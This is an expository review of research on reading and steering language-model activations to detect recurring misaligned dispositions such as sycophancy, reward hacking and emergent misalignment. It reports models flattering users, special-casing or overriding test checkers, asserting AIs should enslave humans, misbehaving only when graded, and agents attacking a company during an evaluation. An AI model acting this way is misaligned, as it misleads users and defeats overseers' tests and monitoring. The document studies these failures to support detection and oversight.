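# Internal representations as markers of recurring misaligned dispositions

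## Recurring misaligned dispositions and signals inside the model

A large language model is first pretrained to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, a developer turns it into an assistant, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write answers that earn a high score. The finished model sometimes behaves in ways its developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Some of these faults recur. After a developer trains away one form of a fault and tests no longer detect it, a related form appears in the next model.

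A disposition is a model's standing tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the model is currently behaving that way. A symptom is one outward form of a disposition. Flattery and agreement with a false claim could be two symptoms of one disposition to please the user, or they could be unrelated habits that look alike. Some researchers now look for dispositions inside the model using markers, which are quantities they compute from its internal activity and treat as signs of a disposition.

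### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek the user's approval in unwanted ways. The early tests concerned opinions. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models questions on politics, philosophy and language research from users who had stated their views, and counted how often the answer matched the user's view. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran these tests on Google's PaLM models and found that the smallest one repeated the user's opinion 26% more often after instruction tuning, a stage of training on tasks phrased as instructions. They also tested factual claims. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models disagreed with the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446, but the models tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed it.

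Wei and colleagues also tried to remedy this by fine-tuning the models, that is, training them further on a small dataset of claims whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion. The rate at which the models matched the user's opinion fell by between 4.7% and 10%. The larger models also now rejected the false sums almost every time, although the new data contained no arithmetic, but the smallest model accepted every false sum. So a remedy aimed at one symptom can also reduce another, which is some evidence that the two have a common cause.

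In a footnote, the same team mentioned that ChatGPT and Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments. Two months later, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, reported sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two studies used different tests and may have used different versions of the models. Sharma and colleagues let the assistants write freely and put pressure on them in several ways. When a user doubted an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion from an unsure user cut LLaMA 2's accuracy by as much as 27%. The assistants judged a poem or an argument more favorably if the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

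Sycophantic praise came to public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so this was not quite a case of an old test missing a new form. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) sets out to measure excessive praise separately, and treats it as an explicit form of the tendency that elsewhere appears as quiet validation.

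Researchers keep finding new ways the behaviour can arise. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a profile of the user directly before the question, as an assistant with memory might, and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score by exploiting how the score is computed. In programming, the simplest form is special-casing, where the model writes code that returns the expected output for the tests it can see and solves nothing else. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited test cases and other systems used cached answers or manipulated the performance timer. The survey warns against pooling these cases into one rate,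 because each depends on the task and the software around the model.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a small-scale example of this substitution. During training, models earned approval from an automated judge by writing overlong replies, repeating earlier turns and packing several alternative lines into brackets. After the researchers added filters and a length-based reward, other hacks appeared. The paper reports this in an appendix and gives no rates, so the example does not show how often the substitution happens.

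*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides firmer evidence. Its models learned in one training environment to override the program that checked their answers. On HumanEval, an ordinary programming benchmark, they then used a different trick, hard-coding answers to the visible tests. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed exploit-like behaviour. The paper concludes that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit proxies for success, rather than a particular technique. That reading is plausible, but the two tricks are fairly similar, since both involve gaming a code checker.

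The distance was much larger in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR counted about 700 participants among some 1,200 communicating agents and judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The Decoder reported in August 2026 that METR wants investigations of such incidents to assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes.

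These episodes involve models from several developers, so they do not show one disposition persisting through successive models in a single lineage. Not every measurement shows an increase, either. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found no significant trend over time across all the models it covered, and a falling rate among Anthropic's reasoning models.

### What a behavioural score leaves open

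Suppose a model flatters users in 40% of test conversations before a round of training and in 5% afterwards. This drop could occur because the disposition to please has weakened. It could also occur because the model has learned only to avoid certain phrases of praise that lowered its reward, and now pleases users by agreeing with their false claims instead.

A lower sycophancy score can mean that a model has become harder to correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often six models changed a factual answer when a user contradicted it and when a supposedly reliable source did, such as a textbook or a tool result. Models that gave way less to users also gave way less to the reliable sources. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with identical scores may also fail for different reasons, one because it seeks approval and the other because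 it avoids conflict, so the same fix may not work on both.

The natural response is to write more and better tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 prompts that crosses five kinds of content with seven kinds of social pressure, and varies the stakes and how open the user seems to disagreement. It counts agreement as a fault only where the claim called for correction. Such wide testing deserves real weight, especially when a model improves on forms that its training never touched, as the larger PaLM models did with the false sums. But a test suite can contain only the forms that somebody has thought of, and optimisation can affect different forms differently. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers more and more strongly with a preference model, a network that predicts which answers human raters will like, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. A developer who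 tracked only the falling ones would have wrongly concluded that sycophancy in general was declining.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

Researchers who look for internal markers hope that various symptoms share a cause they can observe more directly. Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model maintains a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The values at a given layer and token are called activations. For example, in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) collected conversations in which a user pushed back and the model either gave way or held its ground, and recorded the residual stream at each conversation's final token.

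A direction is a line in the space of activations, and researchers read a model's position along it as the strength of some property. The simplest way to find one is the difference in means: average the activations on texts that have the property, average them on texts that lack it, and subtract. Take a toy model with two numbers per token instead of thousands. Two flattering answers give activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with average (5, 2). Two plain answers give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with average (2, 1). The direction for flattery is then

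(5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1).

We score a new answer with activation (4, 2) by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the direction, adding the products, and dividing by the direction's length: (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / √10 ≈ 4.4. The average flattering answer scores 5.4 and the average plain one 2.2, so the new answer is closer to the flattering average. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the direction represents only flattery. If the flattering answers were also longer, the direction would partly reflect length, which is why Baez and colleagues balanced the lengths of their conversations.

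Cosine similarity compares two directions u and v by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If the direction for flattery is (3, 1) and the direction for agreement with false claims is (1, 3), their cosine is 6/10, or 0.6. Baez and colleagues computed the cosine for yielding on facts and yielding on opinions, and got +0.84 in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT but −0.11 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is an early sign that sycophancy may be a single disposition in one model and several in another.

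A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Given 500 conversations in which a model gave way and 500 in which it did not, a probe learns a weight for each number in the activation vector and uses those weights to sort new conversations. On factual disputes in Gemma, the probe that Baez and colleagues trained reached an AUC of 0.98, which means it ranked a randomly chosen sycophantic conversation above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one 98% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

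Unlike difference in means and probes, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few of them for any given text. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder latent, or latent for short. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most; one active mainly on contracts and statutes would presumably stand for legal language. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o.

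A property that is readable from a model's activations may still have no effect on what the model does. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the toy model, subtracting the flattery direction (3, 1) once moves (4, 2) to (1, 1), and the test is whether the answers become less flattering. Baez and colleagues used steering to move Llama's rate of yielding on opinions over a range of 59 percentage points. Steering is crude, and OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) acknowledges that answers sometimes become incoherent or break off at strengths high enough to change behaviour. Ablation removes the direction, turning (4, 2) into (−0.2, 0.6), whose reading along (3, 1) is zero. If the model still flatters as much as before, its flattery did not depend on that direction.

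Finally, researchers need cases where the right answer is known. A model organism is a model that they deliberately give a fault so they can test detection methods on it. For example, a team might train a model to praise every poem, however bad, and then check whether a proposed marker rises.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence on internal markers comes from model organisms made in the same way. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026; first preprint February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. In reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave harmful or illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology.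 Betley and colleagues use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data.

They measured it with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They sampled answers, had another copy of GPT-4o score each from 0 to 100 for harm, and used a similar judge to discard incoherent replies. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. These rates depend on the questions and the grader, so they can't be compared with those from Wang and colleagues, who used 44 prompts and a stricter grader that did not count a mere wish for more power as misaligned. Some answers are easy to judge. For example, a model that OpenAI had trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money.

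In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Only the request differed between the two insecure-code datasets, so flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent the assistant seems to have in the training data makes the difference. One hypothesis they discuss is that shared internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so that strengthening one such feature brings out the other behaviours. In support, they cite persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, and a "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o.

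These models also show that a behavioural test can easily miss a fault. They mostly still refused openly harmful requests, so they would have passed a test of refusals. Some seemed aligned on the eight questions but gave misaligned answers when they had to reply in Python code. Others misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger word.

A marker would be useful here if it detected the fault in all these conditions, including those in which the answers look fine. One question is whether a single signal covers many symptoms, so that activation along a direction found from flattery also rises when a model gives in to users on factual questions. Another is whether the marker still works on later models. A developer wants to apply last year's marker to this year's model, but the new model has different post-training and may have been pretrained from scratch, so the old direction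 may not represent the same thing.

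## What a marker must do to count as symptom-invariant

Psychologists have long had a version of this problem, because they can't observe intelligence or depression directly and have to infer it from answers to test questions. Comparing people who differ in age or native language is fair only if the test relates to the underlying quantity in the same way in each group. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. For example, if an arithmetic test consists of word problems in English, a pupil who has just begun to learn English will score lower than a native speaker who is equally good at arithmetic, so the gap between their scores partly reflects their difference in English.

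The same idea applies to markers in language models. Let g stand for the circumstances of a measurement: the symptom, the context or the model generation. The simplest model is then

reading = intercept(g) + slope(g) × disposition + noise.

The reading is the marker's value. The intercept is the average reading when the disposition is absent, and the slope is how much the reading rises per unit of disposition. Noise is any other variation in the reading between conversations. A marker is symptom-invariant if its intercept and slope are the same for every symptom, so that the reading depends on the strength of the disposition and not on the form it takes. If both also stay the same across models, a developer can reuse the marker and its threshold on a new model.

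### Slopes and intercepts

Suppose a marker has a slope of 3 for flattery and 1 for agreement with false claims, with an intercept of zero for both. A model with one unit of the disposition gives an average reading of 3 while it flatters. Further training then shifts the disposition from flattery to agreement with false claims without weakening it. The average reading falls to 1, and a developer who relies on it concludes that two thirds of the disposition has gone. The developer would have made the same mistake with a behavioural score. If the slope for false claims were zero, the marker couldn't detect that symptom.

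Unequal intercepts cause a different error. Suppose the average reading is 0 in ordinary conversations about poetry and 1 in ordinary conversations about health, perhaps because answers about health have a more soothing tone. A harmless model will then seem more sycophantic whenever more of its users ask about health, even though the marker may still separate sycophantic conversations from others within each topic. Computing the AUC separately for each topic won't reveal this problem, because the AUC depends only on the order of the readings, and adding 1 to all of them leaves that order unchanged. A marker could therefore have an AUC of 0.98 on each of five symptoms and still need a different threshold for each.

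Psychometricians call equal slopes metric invariance, and equal slopes and intercepts scalar invariance. Equal slopes are enough to compare changes, because a two-point fall in the marker then means the same reduction in the disposition, whichever symptom the model shows. To compare levels, for example between this year's model and last year's, a developer also needs equal intercepts.

### A worked example

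Suppose a marker for sycophancy has noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and normal conversations have an average reading of 0. The developer flags every conversation with a reading above 1.645, because only 5% of normal conversations exceed that value. The share of sycophantic conversations flagged then depends on the separation, the distance between the average sycophantic reading and the average normal one.

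| Case | Average normal reading | Average sycophantic reading | False alarms | Sycophantic conversations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom A | 0 | 3 | 5% | 91% |
| Symptom B | 0 | 1 | 5% | 26% |
| Symptom C | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Symptom A, next model reads higher | 1 | 4 | 26% | 99% |
| Symptom A, next model reads lower | −1 | 2 | 0.4% | 64% |

For symptom A, the threshold lies 1.355 standard deviations below the average sycophantic reading, so on a bell curve 91% of sycophantic readings lie above it. For symptom B, the threshold is 0.645 standard deviations above the average, and only 26% lie above it. For symptom C, the two kinds of conversation have the same distribution of readings, so the marker does no better than flagging 5% of conversations at random. On the same assumptions, the AUC of 0.98 that Baez and colleagues obtained for factual disputes in Gemma corresponds to a separation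 of about 2.9, close to that of symptom A. Symptom B would have an AUC of 0.76.

Suppose the next model's normal reading is one standard deviation higher, perhaps because post-training made all its answers warmer. The old threshold now gives false alarms in 26% of normal conversations. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations are sycophantic, the developer used to get 91 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and now gets 99 correct alarms and about 2,570 false ones. A downward shift of the same size may be more dangerous, because the drop in alarms looks like an improvement while the marker misses over a third of the sycophantic conversations.

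A developer who wants to judge a whole model can average the readings from many conversations. With 100 independent conversations, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1, so even the weak signal for symptom B is ten standard deviations from normal. Averaging therefore makes up for a small slope, provided it isn't zero, but it can't correct a shifted intercept. If the next model's normal reading is 1 instead of 0, averaging only makes the developer more certain of a false alarm. So stable intercepts may matter more than large slopes for judging whole models.

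### The argument in four premises

The case for a symptom-invariant marker needs four premises:

1. The symptoms share a cause inside the model.
2. The model represents this cause in its activations, in a form that a simple marker can read.
3. The reading follows the cause, and not the topic, the tone or traces of the training data.
4. The relation between the reading and the cause survives retraining.

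If all four premises hold, a developer can build a marker from one symptom in one model and use it to detect other symptoms in later models. Each premise can fail separately, and testing each one requires a different kind of experiment.

Researchers test whether symptoms share a cause by changing one and watching the others. The PaLM result on false sums came from such a test. Other evidence is mixed. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o harmful in general, whereas *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes a Claude model that Anthropic trained on flawed tasks and that misbehaved only when it expected to be graded. The section "Sycophancy as one trait or several" covers the experiments on whether flattery and agreement go together.

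A shared cause might still be hard to read. It could be spread over many layers so that no single direction captures it. It could also lie in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and affect the activations only in certain conversations. A model that misbehaves only after a trigger word may have normal activations until the word appears. Researchers test readability by building a marker from some texts and applying it to new ones. They then use steering or ablation to see whether the model's behaviour depends on what they have found. "Trait directions built from contrasting prompts" covers the main method.

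A marker can accurately separate misaligned models from normal ones by detecting something other than misalignment. If every misaligned model in a study gives bad medical advice, the marker may be detecting medical content. Researchers can test for this by varying the disposition and the possible confounder independently, using good and bad advice on both medicine and finance. The marker should rise for bad advice on either subject and stay low for good advice on both. The insecure-code experiments offer a similar check, since a marker of misalignment should not rise in the control models, whose training examples showed users asking for the flawed code. The sections "Comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning" and "Testing one direction on models misaligned by different data" cover the relevant comparisons.

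To test the last premise, researchers freeze the direction and the threshold, then apply them to a later model without adjustment. This is simple when the later model starts from the earlier one's weights. Separately pretrained models have no common set of axes, and their residual streams may differ in dimension, so researchers must first learn a translation from one model to the other or rebuild the marker from scratch by the same recipe. Rebuilding gives a weaker result because only the recipe carries over. The section "Carrying a direction to later training stages and other models" covers these experiments.

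### A common cause or a label

The rest of the argument depends on the first premise, which is easy to accept too quickly. Influenza is a common cause of its symptoms, because one virus produces the fever, the cough and the aching muscles, and a drug that stops the virus relieves them all. Socioeconomic status is a summary of income, education and occupation. It predicts a good deal about people's lives, but no single cause produces all three components, and a pay rise doesn't give anyone a degree. Sycophancy might be a common cause of sycophantic behaviours, as influenza is of its symptoms, or only a summary of them, like socioeconomic status.

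Correlation alone can't show which account is right. Human raters tend to like both praise and agreement, so training on their ratings could strengthen two separate habits. Models with more of one habit would then have more of the other, even though the habits shared no mechanism. The two accounts make different predictions about interventions. If there is a common cause, weakening it should reduce every symptom, whereas a filter that deletes compliments from the finished answer should leave the other symptoms unchanged. A common cause also implies that, among models with equally strong dispositions, how much a model flatters doesn't help predict how readily it accepts false claims. Under the label account, the two habits could still be correlated among those models.

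Calling something a disposition doesn't establish that an inner state lies behind its symptoms either. Gilbert Ryle pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that many dispositions have an open-ended variety of symptoms. A hard object resists deformation, but it also makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who bumps into it. He remarked that Jane Austen needed a great many situations to show her heroine's particular kind of pride. But Ryle thought that calling someone proud only describes what they tend to do, which lets us predict their behavior. He denied that it reports a hidden inner state. On his view, a model could be thoroughly sycophantic without having an inner state for a marker to detect.

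David Armstrong and other philosophers argued that a disposition must have some underlying basis, as the brittleness of glass does in its molecular structure. That seems right for language models, whose behaviour must come from their weights and their input. But the symptoms of a disposition may not all share one basis. Ten mechanisms could together make a model sycophantic, and a direction that tracks one of them would be a marker for only some of the symptoms.

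### Persona vectors as gateway features

One specific candidate for a common cause is a persona, a character that a model adopts. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses personas as part of one possible answer to which of the entities connected with a language model, if any, we should regard as a mind. It defines a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that observers can recognise again elsewhere and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits.

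They propose that persona vectors are gateway features, meaning single directions that shape a model's behaviour in most or all contexts. In their view, the weights hold many routes from question to answer, some of which contradict each other, and the model's position along a persona vector determines which routes are open. Such a feature would support the first two premises, because it would be a shared cause that is also readable.

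Beckmann and Butlin's main argument starts from emergent misalignment. A dataset of insecure code contains no medical advice, political opinions or dinner invitations, so fine-tuning on it can't plausibly have taught a model malicious answers on all those subjects. The model must already have been able to produce them, and the fine-tuning made them accessible. A single shift along a persona vector could do that. Some fine-tuning methods can add the same vector to the residual stream at every token, and if that vector points along a persona direction, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering. They also cite evidence that training reduces error faster by shifting the model along a persona vector than by teaching it the narrow behaviour alone.

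A second argument is that steering has the most effect in a narrow band of middle layers and almost none in the late ones. We would expect this of a switch that has to be set before the model takes one route or another.

Beckmann and Butlin consider the hypothesis well supported, but building a marker requires stronger evidence. The argument from emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning drew on existing abilities. Several directions rising together would explain the spread of bad behaviour as well as a single direction would, and Beckmann and Butlin note that separately discovered persona vectors shift together during fine-tuning. Steering in late layers might fail only because too few layers remain for the change to affect the output.

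If steering a model along a direction makes it misbehave in many contexts, the direction is one sufficient cause of misbehaviour. For the direction to serve as a marker, though, misbehaviour of the relevant kind must always involve it. A model might learn through reinforcement learning to special-case tests without moving along the "evil" direction, and the marker would then miss this behaviour. The hypothesis also requires a gateway feature to have only some effect in most contexts. It doesn't require equal slopes, so a marker built on a real gateway could still work well for symptom A and poorly for symptom B.

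The same paper describes how a reading can depend on the persona the model has adopted. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that represents how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, its reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model adopted an evil persona, the reading for phishing became high. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction representing whether a claim is true depends on persona in a similar way. Beckmann and Butlin infer that such readings track the preferences or beliefs of the current persona, not those of the model independently of any persona. This limits what an auditor can learn from one set of conversations, since a model may be able to adopt a persona that none of them brings out.

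### Misalignment as a property of a computation

Developers have begun to define misalignment by what happens inside the model. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* defines it as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. To count as misaligned, the computation must influence the output, or plausibly be able to. It must also be one that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation, perhaps through interpretability tools that don't yet exist, would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with Claude's constitution, which describes the model's intended character and values. The computation doesn't have to be observable. Scheming within a single forward pass (the run through the model's layers that produces one token) counts as misaligned even if the output looks harmless.

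Under this definition, good behaviour doesn't show that a model is aligned, which is a good reason to look inside it. But a computation is an event and a disposition is a standing tendency, so a model with a strong tendency to cheat on tests may perform no misaligned computation while it converts a recipe to metric units. The report's closest concept to a broad disposition is pervasive misalignment, which occurs over a wide range of inputs. Context-dependent misalignment, by contrast, arises under conditions narrow enough for training and evaluation to miss.

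The definition also doesn't commit Anthropic to the view that misaligned computations share a cause. It groups computations by how a reasonable person would judge them, so a plan to deceive an auditor and a plan to help a burglar could both count as misaligned without sharing any mechanism. "Latent" here means only that the property may be hidden. A developer could accept the definition and still doubt that one marker will ever detect most misaligned computations.

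*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary that quotes the definition, welcomes it but raises several objections. One is that a computation may break a rule for good reasons, so the definition should require that the reasonable person find it unjustified on reflection. Another, credited to Nate Soares, is that an AI that launches subagents carelessly could bring about a misaligned system even though its own computations were merely sloppy. The objection most relevant to markers is that misalignment may depend on context, and the context that brings it out could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. The developer would then have no readings from that condition and would have to assume that the intercept and slope measured in tests also apply outside them.

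Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low relies heavily on its tests and monitoring not having found misaligned actions. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that many claims in Anthropic's report depend on an earlier claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. If models can't hide misaligned actions, then finding none is evidence that there are none. An internal marker could provide evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption. But if researchers have checked the marker only against misbehaviour they could already see, they have no grounds for trusting it to detect misbehaviour that a model hides.

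### The circularity problem

Researchers cannot observe the strength of a disposition directly. If a marker gives a high reading but behavioural tests find nothing wrong, the reading may reflect a hidden disposition or be a false alarm. If researchers use further behavioural tests to decide which, the marker can never be better than the tests it was supposed to improve on, but if they simply trust the marker, no result could count against it.

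When the new model's average reading rises by 1, the intercept in the equation may have risen by 1, or the disposition may have grown by 1 divided by the slope. Both explanations predict the same readings, so collecting more readings can't show which is right. A developer could reset the scale by taking the new model's readings on ordinary conversations as the zero point, but this assumes that the model is normal, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

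Physicists had a similar problem with early thermometers. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed a thermometer they already trusted. In the 1840s Victor Regnault made progress with a weaker test, which could show that something was wrong with a type of thermometer but couldn't prove that it was right. He compared thermometers of the same type made with different kinds of glass, and distrusted any type whose instruments disagreed with one another.

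Research on markers can proceed in much the same way, with two additional resources. The first is the model organism. Researchers might train five copies of a model on data in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the answers flatter the user. They wouldn't know how strong the resulting disposition was in each copy, but they could reasonably expect it to increase in that order, and a good marker should increase with it. They could also make organisms from the next model and compare copies with and without the added fault, which would help them distinguish a shifted intercept from a stronger disposition.

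The other resource is a symptom the researchers didn't use to build the marker. If they built it only from flattery, they can test it on agreement with false claims, and on topics missing from the original texts. The most demanding test would use a model organism trained to stop praising users but still give in to them on facts. This organism would score low on flattery, but a symptom-invariant marker should still give a high reading.

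These tests don't fully remove the circularity, because researchers control the training data but not the disposition it produces. A copy trained on flattering answers may have learned only to praise people, in which case a low marker reading on false claims would be correct. To find out, researchers have to check whether the copy accepts false claims, so they still rely on behaviour. But that behaviour wasn't used to build the marker, so the two aren't guaranteed to agree.

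Artificial faults may also differ from natural ones. A fault produced by a short round of fine-tuning on uniform bad data could leave a much cleaner trace than one that emerged gradually during long reinforcement learning. The origin of the fault is therefore also part of g, and the slope might be 3 for model organisms and 1 for faults that arise by accident. Researchers can estimate the slope for accidental faults only from real failures. They would need to fix a marker in advance, wait until a released model turned out to have a fault that the tests had missed, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, and then check whether the marker's reading was already high before anyone noticed the fault.

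## Trait directions built from contrasting prompts

Many recent markers use a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Given a trait's name and a short description, an automated procedure returns a persona vector, a difference-in-means direction for that trait. The paper focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), with some experiments on milder traits such as humour and politeness. It tests two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

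### From a description to a direction

Suppose researchers want a vector for evil, which they describe as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. A strong language model turns this description into pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model under study to be evil, and the other tells it to be harmless. The strong model also writes questions that could elicit the trait and a guide for scoring the answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows the same protocol and pairs each of 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction. In its example question, about a neighbour's lost wallet, the evil answer is to take the cash and return the wallet empty.

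The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Researchers discard answers that don't show what the prompt asked for, because some models refuse to play an evil character and their polite refusals would otherwise count as evil answers in the average. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also discard incoherent answers.

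For each remaining answer, researchers average the residual stream over the answer's tokens at a given layer. They then average over answers and subtract. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the result as

v = (1/n⁺) Σ aᵢ⁺ − (1/n⁻) Σ aⱼ⁻,

where the aᵢ⁺ are the averaged activations of the n⁺ answers that show the trait and the aⱼ⁻ are those of the n⁻ answers that don't. To read a new activation h, researchers project it onto the vector:

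p(h) = (h · v) / |v|.

This is the same calculation as in the toy example with flattery, where the new answer scored 4.4.

The subtraction gives a separate vector for every layer. To choose among them, researchers replace h with h + αv while the model writes and keep the layer where this brings out the trait most strongly. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which adapted the recipe, set α to 2 and accepted only layers where the answers still scored at least 50 for coherence. The best layers tend to be in the middle or somewhat later. For example, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reused the original procedure and steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 of 28 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. According to Lambert, the effect grows with α. A model steered towards evil gives slightly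 less ethical advice at 0.5, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

Choosing the layer this way may produce a persona vector that is good for changing the trait but second-best for detecting it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of direction in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Steering worked best at layer 23, while readings were most accurate at layer 32.

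The method also needs a model that will display the trait on request. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard protocol produced no vector in an open-weight model. The researchers could still recover a direction by using a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version. Developers may therefore have the most trouble building markers for the faults they have trained against hardest.

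The vector could also partly reflect compliance with an unpleasant instruction, because every evil answer in the average comes from a model instructed to be evil. A model that is sycophantic in ordinary use has received no such instruction. Tests in which the trait arises without a request are therefore more informative than tests in which the model is prompted to show it.

### Reading a trait before the answer

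Chen and colleagues first tested whether the vector could predict a trait before the model had written anything. They varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the trait, using either system prompts or example exchanges, and projected the activation at the prompt's last token onto the vector. The projections correlated with the judge's scores for the answers, with coefficients between 0.75 and 0.83.

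Most of this correlation came from differences between kinds of prompt, and it was weaker among prompts of the same kind. A system prompt that orders a model to be cruel is easy to recognise from its text, so the test shows mainly that the vector detects overt instructions. It gives less evidence that the vector detects subtle drift in a long conversation.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a similar check with finer gradations. Claude Haiku wrote system prompts that called for a trait at five levels, with five prompts per level, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in the vector readings the level explained. It explained between 73% and 90% for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. The figures were lower for two of the three traits in the original study, at a little over half for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. Some of the shortfall may come from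 the models, since a model told to hallucinate moderately may not do so in proportion, and the check compared the readings with the instructions rather than with the resulting behaviour.

### Predicting what fine-tuning has done

In the most demanding of the original experiments, Chen and colleagues studied traits that nobody had asked the models to show. They fine-tuned the two models on two kinds of dataset. Some contained answers that openly showed evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Others contained domain errors, such as wrong medical advice, insecure code, faulty mathematics and badly argued opinions. Each dataset had a normal version and two flawed versions of different severity. As in other work on emergent misalignment, the effects spread beyond the subject of the training data. A model trained on wrong answers to school mathematics problems showed all three traits.

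To measure the internal change, the team averaged the last-prompt-token activations over a set of evaluation questions, before and after fine-tuning, and projected the difference onto the persona vector:

shift = (ā_after − ā_before) · v / |v|.

Across the fine-tuned models, this shift correlated with the trait's strength in the answers, with coefficients from 0.76 to 0.97 depending on the trait and the model. This is good evidence against the worry about instructions, because vectors taken from models acting a part predicted a change that training had made in the weights, even when the training data concerned arithmetic.

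When the team used the vector for one trait to predict a different trait, they still found correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. This range overlaps with the one for matched traits, so some mismatched pairs had higher correlations than some matched pairs. One reason for the correlations across traits is that flawed data raised several traits together. A developer who saw a large shift along the evil vector would have reason to worry about the model, but couldn't safely conclude that evil was the problem. The result also leaves open whether the traits share a cause.

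### Screening training data

The same vectors can give a warning before training starts. For each prompt xᵢ in a dataset D of N examples, let yᵢ be the answer in the dataset and yᵢ′ the answer that the untrained model would write itself. Chen and colleagues define the projection difference of the dataset as

ΔP(D) = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v / |v|,

where a(x, y) is the model's average activation over the tokens of answer y to prompt x. In the toy example, the average flattering answer scored 5.4 and the average plain one 2.2. If the dataset contains the first where the model would have written the second, the difference is 3.2. Training on this example would push the model towards flattery. If both answers had the same activation, the example would give no push along this direction.

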